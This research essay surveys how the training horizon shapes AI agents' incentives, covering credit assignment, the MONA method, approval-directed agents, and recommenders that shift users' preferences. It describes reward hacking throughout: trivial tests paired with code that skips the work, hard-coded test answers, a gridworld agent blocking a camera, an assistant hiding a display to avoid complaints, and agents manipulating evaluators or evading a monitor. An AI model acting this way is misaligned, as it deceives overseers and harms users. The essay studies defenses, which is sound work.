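Simulating the rest of the lesson did not help. In a separate comparison with a smaller judge, single-turn RLHF with simulation won only 48.5% of the time against the version without it. Lang and colleagues suggest that estimates of a reply's consequences become outdated during training. For example, a clarifying question is worth little if the teacher ignores the answer. The question becomes more valuable once the teacher learns to use the answer, but the earlier judgment of it stays the same. Judging a single turn in hindsight therefore partly measures how an earlier version of the agent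 would have continued.

The experiment used no human evaluators, and the model that supplied the training preferences also judged the main comparison. The results show that the teacher learned to satisfy this judge over a whole lesson, but they don't show that anyone would learn more from the teacher.

Comparing whole conversations also doesn't determine whose interests the agent serves. In another of their experiments, a longer judging window helped an agent acting as a car dealer get a high price at the customer's expense. Trained on comparisons of complete conversations, the agent achieved an average price score of 58.6, about the same as an agent trained directly on the price (58.4).

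This approach extends both the judging window and the optimization horizon to the end of the conversation, which changes the objective, whereas a better learning algorithm would not. An early turn can then earn reward by making a later one more useful, but also by making the judge easier to please. Because of that second possibility, Farquhar and colleagues' MONA keeps the agent myopic.

### Spreading one verdict over a long task

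Agents that write software or search the web usually receive one verdict at the end, such as whether the program passes its tests. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, these tasks typically take 10 to more than 100 turns. In one setup for fixing software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments). *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the discount factor γ is typically 1 in such training, so the agent already optimizes over the whole task.

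GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the model attempt the same task several times and subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If one of four attempts succeeds, every token in the successful attempt gets +0.75, and every token in the others gets −0.25. Mistakes in the successful attempt therefore get the same credit as the decision that made it succeed. These errors average out over many attempts, but in long tasks the noise can overwhelm the signal. Jiang and colleagues report that GRPO becomes unstable as interactions get longer, and that performance sometimes collapses suddenly.

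GRPO's credit is noisy partly because it subtracts the same average at every step. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time overall, but 90% of the time after finding a good source. If it finds one and then succeeds, every later action gets a credit of 0.5, although 0.1 would be more accurate because success was already likely. Subtracting the chance of success before each action makes the credit less noisy. It doesn't change the objective, because subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the chosen action has no effect on the average update.

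Other methods estimate more directly which steps mattered, and most of them keep the final verdict as the objective:

- *VinePPO*, which *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes, generates several continuations from points within an answer and compares how often they succeed.
- *SPRO*, from the same survey, removes one step at a time and measures how much the chance of a correct answer drops.
- Jiang and colleagues group actions that have similar meanings, such as two wordings of the same search query. They give more credit to kinds of action that are common in successful attempts, and combine this with the final score.
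- *Self-Credit* (2026) has the agent end its own summary of the work with a list of the turns that were decisive, usually two to five, and uses the list to assign credit. A missing or invalid list reduces the reward for the whole attempt to zero, which adds a formatting requirement to the objective.

Errors in these estimates can still change what the agent learns. In *Self-Credit*, for example, an agent that names the wrong turns will reinforce the wrong behavior. When developers add step scores from a separate judge to the final verdict, they explicitly change the objective, unless the scores sum to zero whenever the agent returns to the same state, as changes in a forecast do.

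*From Reasoning to Agentic* also proves that records of past attempts may not reveal which actions helped. Suppose an agent chooses between two search tools based on something the log doesn't record, uses each half the time, and always succeeds. The log would be the same whether the first tool always works and the second works only in the cases where the agent chose it, or the reverse. To distinguish these possibilities, a developer can restore the situation before the choice and try the other tool, which is feasible for a program running on a test server. In a conversation with a person, the developer has to simulate the alternative, so the accuracy of the credit assigned to each action depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

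## Short-sighted optimization guided by far-sighted approval

Some safety researchers would deliberately create a horizon mismatch to stop agents from taking early actions that make later evaluations more favorable. They would train the agent to maximize only the reward for its current step, while the evaluator who sets that reward considers the action's long-term effects.

### Approval-directed agents

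Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a particular person would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead takes the action it expects to produce the best result. In chess, an approval-directed agent plays the move its evaluator would consider best rather than the move most likely to win, so it misses a winning move if the evaluator can't see why the move is good.

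The main attraction of an approval-directed agent is that it has less reason to hide its failures. If a developer gives a goal-directed agent a slightly wrong goal, the agent has reason to hide the error, because the developer would otherwise correct it. An approval-directed agent with a careless evaluator does careless work, but it gains nothing by hiding this unless the evaluator would approve of the hiding.

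The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes its evaluator knows whether it will. If the evaluator rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the agent drives across, since crossing has a 99% chance of being the best action. If the evaluator instead rates crossing a bridge that will collapse −1,000, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, and the agent takes a detour.

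### What MONA optimizes

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post about their work, credit Christiano's proposal as a source for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. In state s, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + the average of (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at the following steps. A MONA agent chooses the action that maximizes

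r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is the *non-myopic approval*, the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Both objectives take the future into account. The ordinary agent learns about it from the later rewards it receives, and the MONA agent from the evaluator's forecast. To train a MONA agent, the developer cuts each run into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward and applies a standard algorithm. The agent never adds up successive forecasts, so it has no reason to circle near success as Knox and Stone's far-sighted agents did.

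Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent acts optimally if the approval equals the total reward that perfect behavior would earn from the next step on. They also prove the more practical result that if the approval equals what some expert would go on to earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Suppose a salesperson always asks one useful question and then one pointless one before recommending a laptop. If each question scores −1 and the recommendation scores +5, the salesperson earns 3 per conversation. After the useful question, recommending immediately scores 5, while asking the pointless question scores −1 plus 5 in approval, or 4. The agent therefore skips the pointless question and earns 4 per conversation, while a perfect imitator of the salesperson would earn 3.

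### Hacks that take one step or several

In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action gets a high reward, whereas a multi-step hack, like hiding the export display, combines several steps. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer is a single-step hack, while writing trivial tests so that trivial code will pass them is a multi-step hack.

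MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but not for single-step ones. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a good trade because a single action is easier to evaluate than a long plan, and usually does less damage. A long plan can also lead to situations that no evaluator has seen before. Developers normally deal with a hack by noticing it and changing the reward, which fails if nobody can recognize the hack.

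Their theorem about incentives uses a diagram in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control anything on a path of arrows from its action to a reward it is maximizing. An action affects the current state, which affects the next state, and so on to every later reward, so an agent under ordinary training has an incentive to control all of these states and rewards. A MONA agent maximizes only the current reward and approval, so it has an incentive to control these and the current state, but no later state or reward.

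The proof takes only a few lines given the diagram, so the result depends on the diagram being accurate. If the evaluator gives the approval after watching later steps, for example, the diagram needs new arrows from those steps to the approval, and the agent regains an incentive to control them. The agent always has an incentive to influence the current approval, so it can still gain by misleading the evaluator about the present action.

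### Writing tests, then code

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, using 1,149 short Python problems, of which they kept 500 for evaluation. The agent worked in two turns:

1. It wrote ten tests for the problem. A fixed copy of the same model scored each test for validity and correctness, but ignored whether the tests covered the problem.
2. It wrote a solution. The reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. This counted ten times as much as the score for the tests.

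The ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards. The only difference was that under ordinary training the reward for the code also shaped how the agent wrote tests. The researchers trained each agent ten times and measured code quality with tests that were not used to calculate the reward.

Both agents made fewer obvious mistakes after 300 to 400 training steps. By about 500, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a problem that asked for a function to sort a list, all ten of its tests used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. The tests were correct and the code passed them all. Leaving out the sorting also saved eight characters, worth 0.016 in reward. The MONA agent's code did sort the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent's code returned a constant.

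The ordinary agent ended with the higher measured reward, but the MONA agent did much better on the separate tests. Both agents had tried the trick during training, so lack of exposure alone doesn't explain why the MONA agent avoided it.

It is less clear why the MONA agent wrote good tests. The evaluator gave trivial and thorough tests the same score if they were correct, so its approval gave the agent no reason to write thorough ones. MONA removed a reason to write trivial tests, and the agent presumably kept its habits from earlier training. Simple tests are also easier to get right. The MONA agent made mistakes in some of its more varied tests and could have scored higher by repeating one safe test ten times. That would be a single-step hack, which the theorem does not rule out.

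The model was already too good at these problems to improve much, so the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to ignore this instruction. The experiment is good evidence about which behavior each kind of training favors, but weaker evidence about how much a capable agent would gain from MONA.

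In a third setting, which simulated loan decisions, ordinary training taught an agent to use applicants' nationality despite a monitor meant to prevent this, but training with MONA did not.

### Blocking the camera

The coding task has only two steps. To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a small grid where an agent can push two boxes toward a hole. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But if the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice.

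Each box adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The intended behavior therefore earns slightly less than 1. The hack earns at least 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so an agent that optimizes over the whole episode will always prefer it.

To model the approval, the researchers first computed the best policy under a corrected reward of +1 for the first box and −1 for the second. They used that policy's expected future reward as the evaluator's forecast and added random noise to simulate evaluators with worse foresight. They then varied the agent's optimization horizon from 1 step to 50.

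With accurate approval, the agent with a horizon of one step pushed a single box into the hole, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisier approval, agents with short horizons failed to finish the task more often, so they needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave strong performance without hacking, but the researchers could find it because they knew what the hack looked like. Longer horizons stayed safe when they changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes. However, a designer who doesn't know the hack can't tell how many steps it takes.

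Compared with very noisy approval, having no approval meant that the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it hacked less.

These results are harder to interpret because the paper's general formula for longer horizons adds the approval once, at the end of the horizon, while its description of the gridworld algorithm adds it to the reward at every step. If the experiment followed that description, a longer horizon also counted the same predicted success several times. The main result doesn't depend on this, because the hack earns more than the intended behavior even without any approval.

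The researchers repeated the comparison with a neural network trained by PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes the final figures from the data they released.

| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always hacked, and the agent unlearned the hack about as quickly as a new agent learned the intended behavior. MONA therefore changes which behavior training reinforces, as well as making the hack harder to discover. But the approval came from a policy that already stopped after one box, and a real evaluator would have to work out that the agent should stop there.

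### When approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues allow the evaluator to spend thousands of hours researching an action, consult other models or ask the agent to explain itself. The approval must not depend on what happens after the agent acts. Otherwise, the agent could earn approval by influencing those events.

They tested this rule in the loan task. They had a frozen model complete the task after the agent's first step, and used the quality of its decision as the approval instead of forecasting whether the step was useful. The agent still optimized only one step at a time and had no future self to cooperate with. The hacking still came back, because the agent learned to influence the frozen model.

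The paper ranks six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The evaluator judges whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | The agent can use only plans that the evaluator could carry out |
| The evaluator predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The evaluator has to see why the action helps |
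| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee that a hack will score well |
| The evaluator finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can steer the evaluator into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Only hacks that the simulator can't represent lose their reward |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | This is the same as ordinary training |

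The researchers' main experiments used approval of the second kind. The blog post lists prediction markets as an acceptable source of approval, but the paper warns that traders who notice a hack may bet on its success without mentioning that it is a hack. This risk probably depends on what traders are asked to predict. They have reason to count a hack in the agent's favor if they are predicting its final score, but not if they are predicting how fast a laptop exports video.

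### Two ways to get a false verdict

The shopping experiments in *RLHS* suggest the opposite. Assistants trained on verdicts from evaluators who hadn't seen outcomes learned to make false claims, and showing evaluators simulated outcomes largely fixed the problem. Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattering or misleading someone within one response is a single-step hack. For future systems more capable than people, they would keep feedback based on foresight and address such hacks through *scalable oversight*, which gives evaluators tools or AI assistance to judge work they couldn't judge unaided.

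The laptop example can show that each side has found a real failure. As before, the pleasing advice earns +3 in week 0 but totals −2 over six weeks, and hiding the export display loses 1 point but prevents later complaints. Suppose one evaluator scores the assistant in week 0 and believes its claim that the laptop is fast, while another adds up the shopper's reactions over all six weeks.

| What the assistant does | Score in advance | Score after six weeks | True value |
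|---|---|---|---|
| Gives honest advice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives pleasing advice | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| Gives pleasing advice and hides the display | +2 | +2 | −3 |

Neither evaluator favors honesty. The one who scores in advance sees no reason to hide the display but rewards the pleasing advice, while the one who waits isn't fooled by the advice but rewards the assistant for hiding the display.

The agent's output can affect a verdict by changing what the evaluator believes or by changing the events that the evaluator later observes. *RLHS* blocks much of the first route because a simulator that never sees the conversation determines how the product turns out. The second route stays partly open, since the assistant still influences what the customer does. MONA blocks the second route but not the first. Unlike the simulator in *RLHS*, the frozen model in the loan task read the agent's output and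 acted on it, so the hacking there doesn't show that every use of simulated outcomes fails. A simulator that reported export times directly to the evaluator would defeat the trick with the display, but one that reported only whether the shopper complained would not.

### Combining foresight with hindsight

Simply merging the two scores doesn't work. Hiding the display has the highest total in the table, +4, compared with +1 for the pleasing advice alone and 0 for honesty. Taking the lower of the two scores each time also favors hiding the display, by +2 to 0.

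It would be better to use outcomes to teach the evaluator about laptops, and then have it score the assistant before the outcome is known. An evaluator who has learned from other buyers that the laptop is slow gives the three options 0, −2 and −3, so a myopic agent learns to be honest. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a way to train models to make such forecasts. A model predicts real events using only information available beforehand, and developers score its predictions once the events have resolved. The method is meant to improve prediction, and using it to produce approval for a MONA agent would be new.

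The outcomes used to train the evaluator should come from cases that the agent didn't influence. If the developer keeps retraining the evaluator on the assistant's own customers, the data will show that shoppers complain less when the display is off. The evaluator will then start to approve of switching it off, and the hack will return. The forecaster also needs to be asked the right question, even if it is accurate. If it is asked how satisfied the shopper will say they are in week 5, it will correctly predict that hiding the display raises reported satisfaction.

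Forecasts also help separate bad advice from bad luck. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) points out that feedback based only on outcomes conflates what happened with whether the agent could have anticipated it. If the evaluator records a forecast before each outcome, a developer can check whether the forecasts are wrong on average without punishing the agent for each unlucky result.

The better approach for an agent depends on what it can affect. A shopping assistant influences the outcome mainly through one purchase, and hindsight has better experimental support in that case. An agent that works alone for days on a company's computers can alter logs, tests and reports before anyone reads them, so judging it by later evidence is riskier. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, since Farquhar and colleagues think current systems probably don't need MONA. They want researchers to study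 it before agents can find strategies that people don't understand.

### Fooling the evaluator in a single step

In the coding experiments, some MONA agents wrote a long series of if-statements that returned the expected answer to each test. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this, but such a penalty works only against hacks that need long code. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AI systems routinely hard-code test cases, so the hacks that MONA doesn't prevent are common.

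Letting the agent explain its actions helps the evaluator recognize a good but unfamiliar idea. It also gives the agent more opportunity to persuade the evaluator, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can make single-step hacking more likely.

One reader of the blog post objected that agents trained this way would learn to impress their judges without getting anything done. Farquhar and colleagues replied with the example of an agent that books a restaurant table. An inattentive evaluator might mistakenly approve a click on the menu link, but would then approve going back, and would be unlikely to make the same mistake twice. They would also let the evaluator see the immediate result of each action, which slightly relaxes the rule about outcomes to avoid simple errors.

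The reply is convincing for an agent that makes visible mistakes, but less so for one that argues better than its evaluator. For harder tasks, a contributor to the discussion who had worked on MONA suggested a debate, in which two AI systems argue over which step is best until a person decides. This assumes that a person who hears both debaters is hard to fool. The contributor also argued that misleading someone about one step is harder than misleading them about the result of weeks of work. That seems plausible when the evaluator can understand the step without its context, but doubtful when the step's purpose becomes clear only later.

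### Strategies that no evaluator foresees

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder but recognized as brilliant after the game. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move, because evaluators would give it low approval.

Go has a perfect reward because the rules determine who won. When the reward is flawed, a baffling strategy that scores highly may be brilliant or may be a hack. MONA gives up both kinds of strategy, and how much is lost overall depends on how often each occurs. The agent can still surpass its evaluators by working faster, at greater scale, or with new ideas it can explain.

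Another reader asked why the evaluator shouldn't choose the actions itself. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the agents' true scores rose during training, so the agents ended up better than a frozen copy of the starting model. But in the coding task, the starting model was instructed to perform badly, which makes it easy to beat.

Steven Byrnes, in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), rules out MONA mainly because he doesn't expect it to produce sufficiently capable agents. He does think its principle already offers some protection, because training chat assistants on single replies limits their tendency to seek power over the long term. He expects developers may give up such limits as they trade safety for capability. Training software agents on whole tasks is a move in that direction.

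For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommend trying better monitoring before MONA. But they warn against putting a monitor's verdict into the reward of an agent trained on the whole task. They compare this to using a weak antibiotic, because training removes the misbehavior the monitor catches and can leave the rest. They see a case for using MONA sooner where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures.

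### Choosing the size of a step

MONA's protection depends on what counts as one step. If the coding agent wrote its tests and its program in a single response, the trivial-test trick would become a single-step hack, which MONA would not prevent. If each step were one word, no evaluator could judge whether a step was useful.

Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the evaluator can judge accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than a step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. For an agent that uses a computer, they suggest a step could be perhaps a hundred clicks. The two conditions may conflict for a very capable agent, since a short program can do a lot of damage. Smaller steps also require more evaluations. The software agents described earlier took about 64 turns per task, so judging every turn would require about 64 verdicts per task instead of the one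 needed in ordinary training.

A designer can also keep the steps small and let the agent look ahead M steps. The agent then adds its actual rewards over those M steps to the evaluator's approval of the position it reaches. Rewards beyond the M steps can still matter indirectly, because they affect how the agent will act in the later of those M steps.

A longer horizon usually makes an agent both more capable and more likely to hack, but in one small decision problem in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Because the effect of the horizon is irregular, a short one doesn't guarantee safety. A myopic agent can carry out the first half of a hack because it looks good in its own right, and then find the second half rewarding once the first is done. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches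 for such combinations.

Because the agent optimizes one small step at a time, it depends on the evaluator for consistency as well as foresight. One reader compared a MONA agent to a series of generations, each caring only about itself. The researchers hope that the evaluator will prevent conflicts between steps by approving each one as part of the same plan. An evaluator who plans to wait for 110 but takes 100 when the day comes would make the agent abandon its plans too.

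### Attempts to extend the method

In Camera Dropbox, the agent received approval computed from the correct behavior. Heath replaced this with approval learned from examples. One classifier estimated the chance that a state and action came from a run with the intended behavior, and another estimated the chance that they were part of a hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath suspects that it was undertrained. It had 1,536 steps of experience, equivalent to about 31 full-length episodes, while the original experiments used around a million steps. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Most settings also had only one run. The second classifier needs examples that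 somebody has already identified as hacks, but MONA is meant for cases in which nobody can identify them.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, lists myopic training with approval as a possible defense against reward hacking and acknowledges that the method reduces performance. It describes most related proposals as untested on frontier AI systems and this method as a notable exception. As evidence, it cites the work of Farquhar and colleagues, whose language-model tasks had two steps each.

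The MONA team tried more realistic tasks, but at the time found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models. They also built an auction game in which two agents could earn more by colluding across rounds. Ordinarily trained agents tried colluding but never settled on it, so the game couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented collusion. The core team has since moved on to other projects and invited others to continue. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which proposes a different defense, also leaves hacking over many turns to future work, though it suggests the problem may get worse as agents take more intermediate actions.

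## How the horizon changes the incentive to influence the evaluator

Someone who uses an assistant every day for months may come to want different things from it, partly because of what it has told them. An agent trained on that person's judgments can earn reward by satisfying the preferences they already have, or by giving them preferences that are easier to satisfy. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) find that a longer optimization horizon can either create or remove the incentive to change the person's preferences.

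### An evaluator whom the agent can change

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process by giving the person a *cognitive state*, which covers everything that affects how they judge the agent, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change the cognitive state as well as the world. A person in one cognitive state can also judge what happens in another. For example, they can have an opinion today about how the agent should treat them if they change their mind.

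In the main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him keep or return to his natural views. The table shows how Bob scores each action.

| Bob's views | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob scores each step according to his views at that step. Influencing him gives the agent a reward of −100 at the first step and 100 at every later step, while doing nothing gives 10 at every step. Over two steps, doing nothing has the higher total, 20 compared with 0. Over three steps, influencing Bob has the higher total, 100 compared with 30, and over ten steps the difference grows to 800 compared with 100. If the rewards continue forever with a discount factor γ, influencing Bob has the higher discounted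 total whenever γ is above 0.55.

People also change without an AI system, and someone who discounts hyperbolically may change their mind merely because a date is closer. Carroll and colleagues therefore say that a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of their future cognitive states compared with a policy that always does nothing. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy influences the person.

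This definition includes side effects, so an objective can create an influence incentive even if the agent gains nothing from the influence itself. The theorem behind MONA is narrower and covers only what an agent would gain by controlling something. The baseline can also be hard to define. A recommender system, for example, always has to show something, so "doing nothing" has no obvious meaning.

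The same numbers apply to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged, but once she is energized she wants more nudges. Many people would object to the influence on Bob but welcome it for Diana. Since the numbers are identical in both cases, no general formula applied to them can separate legitimate influence from manipulation.

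### Influence that pays only in the short run

A clickbait headline promises too much, which gets more engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned and less interested in later recommendations. In Carroll and colleagues' example, clickbait is the best choice for a system that counts only the current step.

Suppose a trusting user gives 10 for ordinary news and 16 for clickbait, while a disillusioned user gives 8 for anything. With a discount factor of γ, clickbait now is worth 16 + 8γ/(1 − γ), and steady news is worth 10/(1 − γ). News is better when γ is above 0.75.

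If the system knows when the episode ends, its best plan is to show news until the last step and then show clickbait, because there is no later engagement left to lose. A system that always looks two steps ahead never reaches a last step, so it keeps showing news.

No value of γ is safe for a recommender that could influence both Bob and this user. When γ is below 0.55, the recommender shows clickbait. When γ is above 0.75, it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and between those values it does both. Looking exactly two steps ahead would avoid both harms, but only someone who already knew these figures could choose that horizon.

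### Three effects of a longer horizon

Before this analysis, researchers had given conflicting advice. Some recommended myopic agents to avoid influence, others found examples of influence within a single step, and a researcher at YouTube suggested that a longer horizon could remove some kinds. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by distinguishing three effects:

- *More kinds of influence become possible.* If it takes N steps to teach someone a complex idea or change a preference, an agent with a shorter horizon can't carry out the whole process during training.
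- *Influence has time to pay off.* The agent may have to give up reward while it changes the person, as with Bob.
- *Long-term costs become visible.* The agent can learn that clickbait destroys trust, provided that the loss of trust eventually lowers its reward.

The effects can combine, as in one of the paper's examples, where doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. A horizon of one step is too short to change the person. From 2 to 5 steps, influence is possible but not worthwhile. It is optimal from 6 to 15 steps, and stops being optimal at 16. In a more contrived example, the best choice flips every time the horizon grows by one step. A designer who has found a safe horizon therefore can't assume that a slightly different one is also safe.

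Carroll and colleagues also prove that a long enough horizon creates an influence incentive under these conditions:

- The problem is finite, and nothing in it happens by chance.
- The person has two possible cognitive states and starts in the first. The agent can move them to the second by taking a particular action in a situation it can reach, and they can never go back.
- The agent maximizes the sum of rewards, each scored by the person's cognitive state at that step.
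- After the influence, some policy earns a higher average reward per step in the long run than any policy that never influences the person.

The proof works because influencing the evaluator reduces the agent's reward by a limited amount, while the gain keeps growing with each later step. If influence reduces reward by 500 in total and then adds 2 per step, the agent has a net gain once it counts more than 250 later steps.

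The theorem gives no general figure for how long the horizon must be, and it assumes a cut-off instead of discounting. If the agent loses the 500 immediately and discounts the later gains, influence increases its discounted return only when γ is above about 0.996. The clickbait example doesn't meet the last condition, because average reward falls after the influence. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob's case either, because he recovers his natural views when the system stops, but similar arithmetic applies.

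The theorem also doesn't show that the influence is harmful or that a training algorithm would discover it. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that when users change slowly and unpredictably, the effect of a single recommendation may be hard for an algorithm to learn. The algorithm can then learn mostly from immediate rewards, even if its objective covers a long period.

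### Judging by the initial, current or final self

In the example, Bob's current self scored each step. A designer could instead have his initial or final self score every step. Carroll and colleagues find that each choice can fail.

Judging outcomes by the *initial self* can cause *lock-in*, even though it seems to remove any reason to change the person. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, the optimal policy keeps him that way and pulls him back if he loses interest. Relearning his preferences later may not help, because by then he asks for more of the same.

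The initial self can also favor influence that the later self regrets. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man most wants to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. An agent that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although as a poet he rates every step at −10.

Using the *current self* rewards the agent for making people easy to please. Suppose someone rates inaction 5 and influence 0, and being influenced raises both ratings by 20. They prefer inaction both before and after being influenced. But an agent that maximizes the sum of their ratings at each step will influence them at every step except the last, because doing so lowers the current rating by 5 and raises the next one by 20.

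A defender of current-self judging could reply that if the ratings are correct, the influenced person really is better off, but this assumes that a rating of 20 means the same thing before and after the change. Bob's natural self could try to prevent the influence by lowering his rating from −100 to −10,000, but the conspiracy theorist could raise his own ratings in return. The model doesn't determine which of them is exaggerating.

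When the *final self* is the evaluator, nothing discourages the agent from persuasion, because earlier objections don't count. Influencing Bob increases the agent's reward even with a horizon of one step, since he is already a conspiracy theorist when he judges the outcome. Similarly, suppose Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. If soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging better habits, the assistant learns to soothe her. She sincerely approves in the end, although her earlier self might have been horrified.

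Hindsight feedback is less useful when the assistant can change what the evaluator wants. A shopper who has learned how slowly a laptop exports video can better judge the advice to buy it, because they know more and still want the same thing. But if the assistant has meanwhile persuaded the shopper that export speed doesn't matter, a later evaluation won't correct the advice.

Carroll and colleagues compare five other objectives and find that they also permit undesirable influence or are too cautious. One of their own proposals, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as inaction. It would let an assistant help someone who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, because every possible self prefers either career to staying undecided. But it permits only inaction for Bob and Diana.

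Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that designers should govern how preferences change instead of treating them as fixed. They note that societies already shape some preferences on purpose, for example through moral education and campaigns against smoking. They want AI systems to support changes that people endorse on reflection and to protect people from manipulation. For Diana, this would mean asking whether she endorses the nudges when she thinks about them calmly, but someone would still have to decide which of her moods count as calm.

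### Why RLHF resembles two of these objectives

Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF both to judging by the final self and to a myopic objective. Which comparison fits depends on what counts as a step. If each step is one token, a response is a long series of actions, and the evaluator judges all of them after reading the last. Flattery, an authoritative tone or a convenient omission anywhere in the response can affect the overall judgment. If each step is a complete response, training is myopic, as Knox and colleagues also observed.

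Training like InstructGPT's fits both descriptions. The model can use a whole response to win the evaluator over, but it gains nothing from how that response affects the evaluator's later verdicts. Carroll and colleagues concede that the token-by-token description stretches the idea of changing preferences, because it treats every word as a possible influence and assumes that evaluators return to the same state of mind before each new response.

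How developers collect and use feedback can determine which of the user's selves is the judge. If users rate every turn and training adds up the ratings, the current self judges each turn. If they rate the conversation once at the end, the final self judges. If developers first train a reward model on what a user wants, then keep it fixed while training the agent on long simulated conversations, the initial self judges.

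We would expect sycophancy if RLHF rewards persuasion, but sycophancy isn't conclusive evidence that it does. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models can be sycophantic before any feedback training, though another researcher couldn't reproduce this on OpenAI's base models. It also cites a finding that preference datasets reward responses that protect the user's self-image. Feedback training may therefore strengthen a tendency that models already have.

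### Recommenders with longer horizons

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a three-week test on a small share of live traffic. It compared a system that estimated the long-term value of each recommendation with the existing system, which optimized immediate engagement. Users of the long-term system had consistently and significantly more engagement time per session.

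The "long term" in this approach is fairly short. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), designers choose γ to reflect the expected session length. The system therefore has little incentive to account for what a user will think of their viewing habits a year later. Addiction can also raise engagement time, so the test doesn't show that users were better off. Carroll and colleagues warn that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might create an incentive to encourage addiction. They leave open whether real recommenders discover such strategies.

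A far-sighted recommender may perform better for reasons other than its longer horizon. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes another video recommender, where correcting for showing several videos at once raised watch time by 0.85%. Its developers never varied the discount factor, so nobody knows how much planning ahead contributed. A recommender trained one step at a time can also acquire longer-term incentives if its developers keep retraining it on its own results. Researchers are still extending horizons. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a method that uses recorded data to maximize the return over a whole session.

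A longer horizon can also bring more people within the agent's influence. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) describe research on recommenders that plan far enough ahead to consider what keeps both content providers and users on a platform. They argue that neither a long nor a short horizon is inherently better. They want designers to document their chosen horizon and the alternatives they rejected, so that regulators can examine the decision.

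Simulations let researchers measure preference changes that don't show up in engagement figures. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard algorithm learned to change simulated users' tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tested a penalty for such changes. The table shows how well the recommendations satisfied three versions of the simulated users' preferences.

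| Preferences used for scoring | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the recommender produced | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

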